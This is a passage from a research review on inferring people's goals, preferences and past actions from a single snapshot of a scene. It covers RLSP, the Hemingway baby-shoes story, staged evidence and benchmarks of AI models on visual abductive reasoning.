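|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the past | Exactly T steps | Up to ten steps | Any length |
| Moment of observation | The end of the T steps | The end of the simulated past | A random point on the way to the goal |
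| Start state | Known, or given a prior | No prior | Given a prior |
| Result | The best weights | Weights and a policy for a robot | A probability for each goal |

Fixing the length of the past would change the result in the corridor example. If the visitor in cell 4 walks directly and came in one step ago, they used the door at 5 and want goal 2. If they came in four steps ago, they used the door at 0 and want goal 9. Any other length makes the photograph impossible. The random-moment likelihood averages over all these cases, which gives goal 2 a probability of 71%.

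The moment of observation matters most when a task is unfinished. RLSP assumes that Alice plans only up to the moment the robot looks, so it cannot explain anything in the room as preparation for something she will do later. If the robot arrived on moving day, it might infer that she likes having boxes in the hall. The snapshot model allows for people being partway through a task when they are observed, so a robot using it could infer that the boxes are on their way to another room.

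The methods also serve different purposes. RLSP returns a single set of weights because a robot needs one to act on, while Chandra and colleagues want probabilities that match human uncertainty. Shah and colleagues tried a version that samples from the whole posterior, but set it aside because it was slower and noisier. They point out, though, that a robot with such a posterior could tell which of Alice's preferences it was unsure about and ask her.

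### The room as one kind of feedback

A robot can usually learn from more than the state of the room, because Alice may also show it what to do, correct it or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices. Each kind of feedback has a set of options the person could have chosen and a rule, which they call the *grounding*, that links each option to behaviour whose reward the robot can evaluate. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do.

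The options are all the states people could have left the room in. The grounding links each state to the pasts of length T that end there, all equally weighted. The probability of a state is then proportional to exp(β × the average reward of those pasts).

This formula can differ a good deal from RLSP's, though Jeon and colleagues describe the two as almost the same. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts that lead to a state, so a state that people can reach in many ways is more probable. The new formula averages over those pasts, so their number makes no difference. Suppose there are ten equally easy ways to leave a pair of shoes by the door, only one of which lines them up, and the robot records only whether they are lined up. Under RLSP, someone who doesn't care lines them up 10% of the time, and someone who values it at 3 does so 69% of the time. With β at one, the new formula gives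 50% and 95%. Neat shoes are therefore about 7 times as likely from the person who cares under RLSP, but only about twice as likely under the new formula. RLSP seems closer to common sense here, because neat shoes are stronger evidence that someone cares when there are many ways to leave them untidy.

The common format lets the robot combine different kinds of feedback. If they are independent once the reward is known, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, using both an untrodden carpet and something Alice says as evidence about the reward.

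### States that nobody chose

RLSP infers people's preferences only where their actions made a difference. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. We very much want it there, but nobody put it there and we have it in spite of what people do, so RLSP would infer nothing from its presence. The researchers consider this unimportant for household robots but potentially serious for more capable systems, which could change conditions that no human has ever had to protect.

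People also live with states they dislike. Lindner and colleagues imagine Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. If the robot knows how little time he has had, it can explain the mess without supposing that he likes it, but it still can't tell how clean he would want the room to be. Most rooms also have several occupants, and neither version of RLSP models more than one person. If one occupant opens the window every morning and another shuts it every evening, a robot that arrives at noon will find it open and assume a single occupant who likes fresh air.

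Conflict with instructions is harder to avoid, because Alice gives an instruction when she wants something to change, and the inferred reward usually favours leaving things alone. Adding the instruction's reward to the inferred one is a compromise, with the balance set by λ. Shah and colleagues also tried using the instruction as the prior for Alice's preferences, which sounds more principled and worked about as well. But this assumes that she was already pursuing the task, and she may be asking because she was not.

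"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" suggests separating the task Alice was doing from the conditions she kept to while doing it. A robot sent to the purple door doesn't need to know that she was heading for the black one, but it should still avoid breaking the vase. If several people with different tasks have used the room, the preferences they share are probably those conditions.

### Preferences and irrationality

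Everything so far assumes that Alice is noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

Their first result takes one line to prove. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward. If Alice walks around the vase, she may value it and plan well, or she may want to smash it and plan so badly that she misses it every time. Watching her in more rooms doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every state, which is far more than the state of one room reveals.

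The paper's main result is that simplicity does not rule out the second story, even though it seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A programmer can turn a sensible account of Alice into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back, which adds almost nothing to the length. Some useless accounts are probably shorter than the sensible one. In one, Alice wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. In another, she wants exactly what she is doing at every moment. Both leave out her biases, whereas a sensible account must specify when she forgets things, puts them off or misjudges them.

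The paper proves the claim about reversed signs, assuming a programming language in which such operations are short. It gives informal arguments that the sensible account is more complex, and labels that claim a conjecture. The reversed signs alone are enough to cause trouble, since a robot that could not tell Alice's preferences from their opposite might do exactly what she hates.

People nevertheless agree fairly well about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. One of these is noisy rationality, which lets RLSP conclude that Alice values the vase. No fact about the room could have justified that assumption.

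Assuming that errors are independent is harmless for vases, but riskier when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Suppose Bob means to clear out his garage every weekend and never does. Under this assumption, each weekend is another small piece of evidence that he likes the garage full, so the robot becomes more confident of this the longer he procrastinates.

Researchers are still looking for better assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to reward from examples in which the reward is already known. Given enough examples of procrastination, such a model could account for Bob's. But somebody has to decide what the people in the examples wanted, so the method still relies on a normative assumption, made when the data is labelled. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who act badly because they are still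 finding out what they like. Its observer sees each state and action in order. A robot that saw only the current state of a kitchen could not tell whether the owner wanted the spices where they were or was still trying them there, unless it knew how long ago the owner had moved in.

### Robots that tidy up

Like RLSP (2019) and Deep RLSP (2021), recent work on household robots learns preferences from observed rooms, but mostly by comparing arrangements instead of simulating the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to put away household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges, shelves and other furniture. Each person arranged six sets of objects in the same furniture. The robot sees five of the arrangements and part of the sixth, and has to place the remaining objects as that person did.

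The paper's method uses the language model GPT-4 to summarise the five earlier arrangements as a list of preferences, allowing for objects that have more than one proper place. It put 59% of objects on the right surface. A method that used one earlier arrangement but not the present one scored 44%. A method that used only the present arrangement, and so came closest to working from a single snapshot, scored 37% on familiar furniture and 31% on new kinds of furniture.

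One arrangement therefore seems to reveal much less than six, but the snapshot method is also a smaller, specialised network without GPT-4's general knowledge of where things go, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of arrangements. When the furniture was already fairly full, the snapshot method made about as few errors as the method with one earlier arrangement. The items already in a half-stocked pantry help show where the rice goes, and an empty pantry lacks that evidence.

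The scores also understate how acceptable the results were, because only each person's own arrangement counted as correct. When 108 online raters compared four methods, they tolerated most differences in placement. Some raters who rejected all four said the owner's preferences were unclear to them too.

These methods assume that people put things where they want them. A coffee mug left in the fridge by accident misleads Ramachandruni and Chernova's method, which doesn't account for mistakes. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, deliberately misplaced one object in five in some test rooms, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.014. The methods may cope well with mistakes, or they may make little use of the room, since a method that ignored it would lose no accuracy. A language model generated the rooms and their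 imaginary owners, so the test is weak evidence of how the methods would handle real people's mistakes.

Collin and Ayub also taught their robot to leave some objects alone, a preference like sparing the vase. A small network trained on one household's earlier arrangements correctly left 56% of such objects where they were, compared with 22% for the language-model method and 47% for a combination of the two. On the 2025 benchmark, the combination placed 61% of objects correctly, slightly above the earlier 59%.

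Neither system accounts for how an object came to be where it is. If a book lies open on the floor under a crowded shelf, a robot that only compares arrangements may learn that the owner keeps books on the floor, while a robot with a model of how books fall can infer that the owner keeps the book on the shelf.

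## Stories, pictures and objects arranged to be read

The snapshot model of Chandra and colleagues treats the observed moment as a random draw from the agent's path. This assumption may suit a security camera image, but not a story, a comic panel or a painting, where an author chose what to show for a reason. The six-word story about the baby shoes seems to depend on readers taking that choice into account, because the same words in an ordinary advertisement would be poor evidence of a tragedy.

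### Where the baby shoes came from

Ernest Hemingway very probably did not write the story. Newspapers were printing similar advertisements before he was born in 1899. Hugo (2013), in *Flash fiction*, found one from 1889 for a $50 baby carriage, "never used", and quite a few others like it. In 1910 a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, quoted an advertisement for a baby's bed and handmade clothes, and described the sorrow behind it. In 1917 William R. Kane, writing in a magazine for authors, outlined a story about a woman who has lost her baby and suggested the title "Little Shoes, Never Worn".

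People began attributing the story to Hemingway much later. O'Toole (2017), in *Concoctions*, traces the connection to *Papa*, a play about Hemingway by John De Groot. Fishelov (2024), in *And This Gives Life to Baby Shoes*, dates the first performance to 1987, 26 years after Hemingway died, and adds that the story became popular through a 1991 book by the literary agent Peter Miller. Snopes quotes Miller's version, in which Hemingway bets a table of writers ten dollars each that he can write a story in six words, then writes it on a napkin. Miller said he heard this from a newspaper syndicator in 1974. If he remembered the date correctly, the anecdote is older than the play, but it is still second-hand and from 13 years after Hemingway's death. The Daily Beast (2013) reports that the website Quote Investigator found no substantive evidence that Hemingway wrote the story.

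### What the words rule out

A reader can infer from "for sale" that the seller owns the shoes, can do without them, and would rather have the money than keep them or give them away. These inferences fit a shop or a family with too many shoes at least as well as they fit bereaved parents. Fishelov notes that the tragic reading raises the question of why the parents did not donate the shoes. They may be poor, or find the shoes too painful to look at.

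The word "baby" makes the tragic reading possible, since unworn adult shoes would suggest only a bad purchase. It also makes innocent explanations more likely, because people give shoes as presents to babies, who hardly need them before they can walk and outgrow them within months.

"Never worn" rules out probably the most common reason for selling baby shoes, that a child wore them and outgrew them. Either no baby was born or survived, or the baby had no use for this pair. Fishelov suggests that the parents may have received two identical pairs, or a present in the wrong size or colour. The phrase is only weak evidence for a tragic explanation over these ordinary ones, because almost any seller would mention that the shoes are new.

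The choice therefore depends on the priors, and unwanted presents are far more common than infant deaths. In July 1921 a writer in the humour magazine *Judge* described brooding over the tragedy that an advertisement for an unused baby carriage seemed to imply. The writer claimed to have tracked down the seller, who explained that the carriage had one seat and the family turned out to need two.

Fishelov agrees that the innocent readings are perhaps more plausible, and explains that most readers still favour the tragic one because it offers a more interesting and meaningful literary experience. But readers also have evidence for the tragic reading that the *Judge* writer lacked, because they were given the words as a story.

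### When somebody chose the moment

Suppose that one in a hundred advertisements for unworn baby shoes follows a death. A reader who finds such an advertisement in a newspaper should give the tragic explanation a probability of 1%. If the reader instead reads it as a story, they must also consider how likely an author would be to make a story of it. If authors are a thousand times more likely to do so with a death in mind than with an unwanted present, the probability rises to 91%.

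The same change applies to the snapshot formula. The 1/length term gives way to the probability that an author with a given aim would show this moment:

p(x | g) = Σ p(s) × p(π | s, g) × p(author shows x | π, aim)

In the corridor, an author who wants to convey that the visitor is heading for goal 9 can show cell 7. This settles the goal but leaves the door uncertain. If the viewer takes the picture for a random snapshot, the probability is one third for the door at 0 and two thirds for the door at 5.

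A viewer who knows that the author wants to convey the goal should consider the two doors equally likely. The door at 5 was more likely only because of the size principle, which no longer applies, since such an author would be equally willing to show cell 7 whichever door the visitor had used.

Which cell works best depends on the aim. The table shows what a viewer who believes the moment was chosen at random would conclude about a visitor who is actually walking from the door at 0 to goal 9.

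| Author's aim | Cell to show | Viewer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the goal | 6 to 9 | Goal 9 is certain |
| Reveal the door | 0 or 1 | The door at 0 is certain |
| Keep the viewer guessing about the goal | 5 | Goal 9 has a probability of 55% |
| Mislead the viewer about the goal | 2 | Goal 9 has a probability of 15% |

All these pictures are genuine, including the misleading one. No single cell reveals both the door and the goal, and none gives the walk from 0 to 9 a probability above one third. A comic artist could solve this with two panels, showing the visitor in cell 1 and then in cell 7.

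### Designing a scene for its audience

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of choice into a general method. In inverse inverse planning, an author chooses actions so that an audience using inverse planning will draw the inferences the author intends. The paper's team includes most of the people behind the snapshot model.

Their main example is an animation of a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen with a pink tile and a green one. Each character may want to reach a tile, and the robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. The cheese is weak, so only 60% of its attempts to move succeed, but the robot can push it. A simulated viewer begins with every combination of goals equally likely and updates the probabilities after each move. To depict a helpful robot, the program tries 500 random starting positions and builds a 15-step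 script from each, looking for the largest value of

Σ P(robot is helping | script up to step t)

The sum runs over all the steps, so the robot should look helpful throughout and not just at the end.

Simply simulating a helpful robot often fails to convey helpfulness. In one such animation, the cheese reaches the pink tile unaided, so the robot goes to the green tile and appears indifferent. In the optimised version, the cheese sets off towards the pink tile, and the robot pushes it there and steps back. To depict hindering, the program has the robot push the cheese into a corner without ever stepping on the tile the cheese wants, because a robot standing on that tile might only want it for itself.

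The researchers also had to keep the scripts believable, so they rewarded those in which the characters seemed rational and the cheese succeeded about as often as it should. An audience that saw the cheese fail ten times in a row would find the story contrived.

The method can also design flashbacks, which let an author choose how the audience will understand a moment it has already seen. In one example, the viewer has glimpsed the robot pushing the cheese east, away from both tiles. If the flashback shows a table blocking the short way to the pink tile and the cheese taking the long way round, the push looks like help. If it shows the cheese heading straight for the pink tile, the same push looks like hindrance.

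In an experiment, 98 people watched animations of both kinds and judged how the robot was treating the cheese.

| Intended relationship | Recognised, optimised for the audience | Recognised, ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary planning. Its animations began from random positions, and in many of them the characters never interacted, whereas the optimiser could choose where everyone started. Some of the optimiser's advantage may therefore come from better starting positions rather than more expressive behaviour. A fairer test would give both methods the same starting positions.

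A second experiment tested expressive behaviour more directly. A hopping lamp pulled a light box up a hill, and the program adjusted the lamp's movements to convince a simulated viewer that the box was heavy. When 35 participants compared this box with an equally light one that the lamp pulled normally, they judged the first box heavier in 95.7% of comparisons. In 68.6% of comparisons, they also judged it heavier than a box that actually weighed five times as much.

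Both experiments used animations, so neither tests the choice of a single moment. Someone making a still picture could apply the method by using the snapshot model as the audience, scoring each possible picture and keeping the best. The corridor table shows this scoring done by hand.

*Storytelling as Inverse Inverse Planning* relates the method to the literary theorist Kukkonen's idea of "probability design", in which a storyteller releases information gradually to shape how the audience's beliefs change. Even a six-word story can do this. After "For sale: baby shoes", a reader expects an ordinary advertisement, and only the last two words, "never worn", make the reader reconsider. "Unworn baby shoes for sale" contains the same information but loses the surprise.

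### Kitchens built for a purpose

Some arrangements are useful as well as informative. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen can often guess what people make there from what is within easy reach. Yang, Wong and colleagues tested this in *From chopped to cooked*, using still pictures of small kitchens modelled on a video game. People judged whether each kitchen was for making tomato salad or onion salad, while a separate group estimated how long each dish would take. The difference in estimated times correlated with the judgments at 0.97. A planner's count of the steps needed for each dish correlated less strongly, at 0.75.

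When people were asked whether a kitchen was for one cook or two, time alone predicted their answers poorly (0.59). Adding the number of cutting boards raised the figure to 0.97, so people apparently also took a second board as a sign of a second cook. The researchers noticed this after the fact and had only 18 kitchens, so it needs another test.

Other participants designed kitchens by choosing where to put a block of furniture. If the cook already knew the dish, the designer only had to shorten the work. If the cook had to guess, the designer also had to make the right dish apparent. In one layout, participants designing for an uncertain cook most often blocked access to the onions. But across all the layouts, the cook's knowledge affected the designs much less than the dish did. This may be because an efficient kitchen already suggests its purpose, so the designer has little to add.

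### Objects placed to keep people out

People also place objects only to influence whoever sees them. Lopez-Brau's examples include a rope a few inches above some grass, an ironing board that reserves a parking space, and a pole and two small benches that show customers in a Bolivian shop that the owner is unavailable. Such objects work because people infer that somebody put them there on purpose. As Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out, the objects do not physically block anyone.

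A rope across a path makes sense if its owner expected passers-by to work out that they should keep off. It is too low to stop them by force, so an observer who considers only physical barriers has to treat it as a mistake. Its position also matters, because everyone who passes has to step over it. A person who deliberately caused that small nuisance probably wants people to go another way. The same rope coiled beside the path inconveniences nobody, so it gives an observer no reason to think its owner wants people to keep away.

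Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, modeled this reasoning by combining everyday physics with theory of mind. The model's predictions matched people's inferences quantitatively. To test whether Americans were only remembering what familiar objects such as traffic cones and airport barriers mean, the researchers used objects with no established meaning and also tested the Tsimane', a people who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Both groups could infer what the objects were for.

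Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger also found that people can remember what an object means after one encounter and recognise that meaning in the next. This supports the idea that people need to work out what a coat on a chair means only once. It also suggests how a convention could start, since a neighbour who has understood the ironing board once can use one too.

An observer who misses the object's purpose will misread the scene, and might take the ironing board for rubbish and move it. Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues argue in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling* that gestures, too, succeed only if onlookers recognise that they are meant to communicate.

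People can also misread a room by overlooking its intended audience. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people display objects at home and at work to show their identity. Someone with a shelf of philosophy books may therefore read them, or may only want visitors to think so.

### Acting for an onlooker

Seeing people both watched and unwatched helps separate what they want from what they want others to believe. In *Action understanding with presentational goals*, Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 100 people 16 picture stories about three characters. Red chooses a piece of fruit before Green does, sometimes while Purple is watching. In one story, Red and Green both prefer apples. Red takes the only apple when Purple is away, but leaves it for Green when Purple is there. Participants judged how Red felt about Green, how much Red cared about Purple's opinion, and what Red wanted Purple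 to think.

The model adds up three kinds of value for Red: the fruit itself, the effect on Green, and how close Purple's belief comes to the one Red wants. It allows for characters who want to seem kind and others who want to seem unkind. Its inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.88 for Red's feelings and 0.96 for the impression Red wanted to make, but at only 0.52 for how much Red cared.

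Btesh and colleagues raised the last figure to 0.97, mainly by assuming that some people use a simple rule: if Red behaves differently when Purple is watching, Red cares what Purple thinks. They added this rule after the original model performed poorly, but the final model also predicted answers about stories left out of the fitting. A regression on the features of each story matched people's average answers about as well as the final model did. The better reason to prefer the final model is that it predicted much more accurately how widely those answers varied.

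The rule about changed behaviour needs at least two observations. Someone who saw only the picture in which Red leaves the apple while Purple watches could not tell whether Red likes Green or only wants to appear to like Green.

### Staged evidence

The detective in the burgled house faces the same problem. The owner could have broken the window and pulled out the drawers to make an insurance claim. Besides what happened and why, the detective must infer whether somebody arranged the scene, whom they expected to examine it, and what they wanted that person to believe. Investigators may also be suspected of planting evidence. Teo, Wu and colleagues recall in *Leave a trace* that the defence in the O. J. Simpson murder trial argued that the police had planted his blood.

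Even a modest chance of staging weakens the evidence. Suppose that Anna or Ben has stolen a snack, that both were equally suspect at first, and that there are crumbs outside Ben's room. Without staging, crumbs would appear there 40% of the time if Ben was the thief and 2% of the time if Anna was, so the crumbs raise the probability that Ben did it to 95%. A thief who tries to frame the other person reverses those two figures. If one thief in ten does this, the probability that Ben did it falls to 86%, and if half of them do, the crumbs are no evidence either way. If every thief did it, Anna would be the more likely culprit, and a thief who expected others to reason this way would do better not to stage anything.

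Teo and colleagues stop this regress after two rounds. In their model, a naive suspect takes a short route, and a naive detective assumes that suspects do so. A sophisticated suspect weighs the length of the route against the chance that a naive detective will make an accusation, and a sophisticated detective takes this weighing into account. Suspects can choose only their route, not exactly where crumbs might fall along it.

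In the first experiment, 100 people drew routes to a fridge and back for characters in nine apartments. Half were fetching a snack and half were stealing one. The thieves' routes to the fridge were about as long as the others', but their routes back, when they would drop crumbs, were about two squares longer. People were therefore willing to take a longer route to mislead a detective, though the model predicted that thieves would add 4.5 squares.

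Another 100 people practised as suspects and then played detective. Those who knew that the thief had tried to avoid incriminating evidence were less certain, with answers about ten points closer to the middle of a slider that ran 50 points either way. Being less certain is reasonable when evidence may be false, but the answers do not show how the detectives reasoned.

The recursive model's predictions correlated with these wary detectives' judgments at 0.93. A rule using only the suspects' distances from the fridge and the crumbs reached 0.95, and was still clearly better after a penalty for its extra parameters. The detectives may have imagined a cunning thief's route, or judged by distance and then moved the slider towards the middle out of caution. Teo and colleagues suggest testing layouts where distance is a poor guide, and penalizing wrong accusations more heavily to give people a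 reason to think harder.

A real detective can also look for traces that someone staging a burglary would overlook. If the owner broke the window from inside, most of the glass should be in the garden. But an owner who knew this would have broken it from outside, and a carefully staged burglary might contain no contradictions that a detective or crime-scene reconstruction software could find. The strength of the glass as evidence therefore depends on how much the owner knew about burglaries.

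## AI systems on photographs, household puzzles and crime scenes

Software that scores goals in the corridor or the gem maze is given a map, the agent's exact position and a list of possible goals. A photograph of a kitchen comes with none of these, so the software would first have to recognise from the pixels that a cupboard is open and a chair stands below it. It would then have to generate goals that might explain the chair, such as reaching the top shelf or changing a light bulb, before it could compare them. Researchers would struggle to check its answer, because there is usually no record of what happened in the kitchen.

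Misreading the scene can change the inferred goal. Suppose the corridor photograph is blurred in a way that is four times as likely with the visitor in cell 4 as in cell 5. Averaging over both positions gives goal 9 a probability of 36%. A program that commits to one position gets 29% if it picks cell 4 and 55% if it picks cell 5, so an error of one cell reverses the answer.

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models handle abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that would best account for an observation. It divides this reasoning into generating hypotheses and selecting one. In a gridworld, the software only has to select, because the experimenters have already supplied the hypotheses. In a kitchen, it also has to generate them, and it can only select from those it generates.

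To score answers without knowing the truth about every photograph, some researchers compare the answers with people's judgments. Others take their scenes from videos or simulators, which record what happened earlier.

### Clues and inferences in Sherlock

The largest of these collections relies on people's judgments. Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, paid annotators to mark three to five details in an image, describe each one literally and write down what they inferred from it. One annotator wrote "wet pavement" as a clue and inferred that it had rained recently. The dataset, Sherlock, has 363,000 pairs of clue and inference for 103,000 images, of which 81,000 are photographs from Flickr and 22,000 are film stills.

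The annotators rated 31% of their own inferences as definite, 51% as likely and 18% as possible. Nobody checked whether the inferences were true, so Hessel and colleagues treat them as more or less plausible rather than as right or wrong. Sherlock also covers much more than people's past actions and goals. In a sample of 150 clues, only 36% were about people, and many inferences are about the present, for example that people wearing nametags don't know each other.

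A model receives an image, a marked region and a possible inference, and scores how plausible the inference is. The researchers use these scores in three tests.

| Test | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the annotator's inference from about 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.4% | Not tested |
| Match the inferences about an image to its marked regions | 30.0% | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Order pairs of plausible inferences as people do | 50% | 64% | 71% |

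The best model was a version of CLIP, which measures how well an image and a text match. The original scores for the last test were 27.1 for the model and 42.3 for people, where guessing scores zero and perfect agreement 100. The gap looks smaller when the scores are converted to the share of pairs in the right order, because people often disagree about which inference is more plausible.

That test was also especially hard for CLIP because, to find plausible alternatives, the researchers chose inferences that another version of CLIP had wrongly scored above the annotator's own. The first test is easier in this respect, since most of the 1,000 candidates come from unrelated images and a model can reject many by topic alone.

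Both the marked detail and its surroundings matter. A smaller CLIP model picked the annotator's inference 31% of the time, but only 18% when it didn't know which region the inference was about, and 25% when it saw only that region. Given only the clue "chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles", a language model guessed that the area was in disrepair. The annotator could see a beach and inferred a habit from the same clue, that nobody takes this furniture inside at night, much as people reason about crumbs.

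### Households with a known past

A model's guesses about what happened before a video frame can be scored if someone has recorded what happened earlier in the video. *Abductive Action Inference* (Tan, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) used single frames from videos of people at home to test whether models could infer which of 157 actions the person had performed so far. A frame had 8.9 correct actions on average. The score is the share of these that appear among a model's ten best guesses.

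People scored 80.6% on a sample of 100 frames. The researchers' best model, a neural network called BiGED that represents how the person relates to each object, scored 60.6%. GPT-3.5, given a description of the same relations, scored 25.2%, but it is far too old for its score to be much evidence about current models.

A simple counting rule scored 48.9%. It lists the actions that most often accompanied the frame's objects in the training videos. For a frame with a cup and a sofa, it would list what people usually did in videos that showed both, wherever the cup was. BiGED scored about 12 points higher than this rule, which ignores how the scene is arranged, even though the arrangement should hold most of the evidence about a particular person's actions.

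Both methods used correct object labels from human annotators. When BiGED used labels from object-recognition software instead, its score fell by 17 points to 43.6%, below the counting rule's score with correct labels.

Inferring the past is also easier on this test than it might seem, because the correct answers include actions still under way in the frame. A model can recognise that someone is holding a cup without reconstructing earlier events. On the last frame of each video, BiGED's score dropped to 49.6%, even though those frames had slightly fewer correct actions on average. More of the actions were probably over by then and had left less visible evidence.

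### A missing ball and a missing event

In *Spot The Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) erased the ball from 150 images of football, basketball and volleyball matches and asked which cell of a 60-cell grid it had been in. Because they had removed the ball themselves, they knew the correct answer. The task is to locate a hidden object rather than infer a past event, but the observer has to use similar evidence, since players look at the ball and move in response to it.

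A random guess would be right about 4% of the time, because the ball usually covers a little more than two cells. People were right 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the sport, and none of the four models exceeded 17%. The models placed the ball near a player in about 90% of their guesses, compared with 65% to 75% for people. The ball was actually near a player only 52% of the time.

When Balamurugan and colleagues first asked the models separate questions about each player's position, posture and gaze, the models' explanations mentioned gaze more often, but their guesses did not become consistently more accurate. An explanation that mentions the right evidence therefore doesn't show that the model used it. The four models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were small or already dated in 2025, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

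Much of the recent work called *visual abductive reasoning* uses video instead of single images. *AbductiveMLLM* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a task in which a model sees a video of several events with one missing and must describe the missing event. The model can see events before the gap, after it or on both sides, so it has far more information than a snapshot would provide.

The system first has GPT-4o mini read captions of the visible events and propose what might be missing. A filter then checks these proposals against the video and keeps the three that best connect the visible events, and Qwen2-VL uses them to write the answer. During training, an image generator also tries to depict the missing event, and its errors help adjust Qwen2-VL. Generating candidates and then filtering them is one way to deal with the lack of a list of hypotheses.

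The system scored 57.0 on CIDEr, which measures how many distinctive phrases an answer shares with a reference sentence. People scored 147.8. Qwen2-VL alone scored 29.3 before training on the task and 50.8 after, so ordinary training accounts for most of the improvement.

CIDEr also rewards writing in the style of the reference. For a video of a man and a dog, the reference said that the man threw a frisbee again and the dog returned it. GPT-4o mini wrote that the owner and dog were training or playing with a frisbee, which is vague but hardly wrong. Its CIDEr score across the whole test was 7.3. On BERTScore, which compares meanings more than exact wording, it came much closer to people, scoring 36.8 to their 40.6. The measured gap between the system and people therefore depends heavily on the metric.

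### Who took the snack?

Simulated households avoid this difficulty because the question has two possible answers and the simulation determines which is correct. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues showed 90 people a plan of an apartment with two occupants, then evidence that one of them had fetched a snack or watched television. The evidence was a second picture showing what had changed, a recording of footsteps and doors, or both. Each person judged 20 scenarios by moving a slider between the two suspects.

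The researchers gave the same problems to GPT-4 and to GPT-4V, a version that accepts images. GPT-4V received the pictures, while GPT-4 received a written list of rooms, objects and positions. Both got the sounds as text. In the table, a score of 100 means complete confidence in the right person, and leaving the slider in the middle scores 50.

| | Picture or sound | Picture and sound | Correlation with people across trials |
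|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 69 | |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 64 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4V | 49 | 51 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues write that both models were not far behind people in overall accuracy. That is fair for GPT-4, but GPT-4V did no better than leaving the slider untouched would have. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it was given the written list and did not have to interpret the scene itself.

GPT-4's low correlation with people shows that the two did well on different scenarios, which doesn't always mean that GPT-4 reasoned worse. In one scenario, crumbs lay closer to one suspect's room, but the recording had ten footsteps on the way to the fridge and 22 on the way back, so either suspect could have taken a roundabout route. People mostly ignored the footsteps when they could see the crumbs, and GPT-4 was far more accurate than they were.

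A simulation model matched people much better, with a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.96 when the evidence was only visual. It extends the cookie-crumb model, which also uses rejection sampling, to the sounds of doors and footsteps. Like GPT-4, it received the layout in written form, so its success shows that it reasons about routes as people do but doesn't show whether it could interpret a picture.

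*MARPLE* replays the actions of two agents one step at a time, so it is not a snapshot task. The observer has to work out as early as possible which agent will, for example, turn on the washing machine.

The two people tested reached 80% accuracy after seeing an average of 48% of the replay. The best simulation method needed 58% of the replay in homes it had trained on and 81% in new ones. GPT-4 needed 95%, but it was given only the current step and the one before, whereas people had watched from the beginning. GPT-4 was also more sensitive to changes in the agents than to changes in the room. In the washing-machine and shower scenarios, where the decisive change was in the appliance, it did not reliably find the right answer even at the end of the replay.

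These tests differ so much in what they show the observer that their scores are not comparable.

| Test | What the observer gets | What it must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues | One image | Whatever a detail suggests |
| Tan and colleagues | One video frame | Actions up to that moment |
| Balamurugan and colleagues | One image | Where the ball was |
| Wu and colleagues | Pictures before and after, sounds, or both | Which of two people acted |
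| Chang and colleagues | Video with an event missing | The missing event |
| *MARPLE* | A replay of both agents | Which agent causes a change |

GPT-4 and GPT-4V are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have tested newer models on related problems, but seldom with a single snapshot.

### Asking a model or having it build one

A researcher can show a large model the evidence and ask it for the answer, or have the model turn the evidence into a small simulated world and leave the inference to a planner. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. Their system, LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to read the instructions and write a program that specifies which objects exist, what actions are possible and what each action does. Gemini also lists the goals or beliefs the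 agent might have, and reads the pictures one grid cell at a time. An inverse planner then calculates which goals or beliefs best explain the agent's actions.

The test problems included the food trucks, several versions of the gem maze, and an astronaut who crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table shows how strongly each method's answers correlated with people's. In the last column, Gemini wrote the program but answered the question itself, without the planner. OpenAI's o3 was an advanced reasoning model at the time.

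| Problem | LIRAS | o3, asked directly | Program but no planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: preferences | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems: ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
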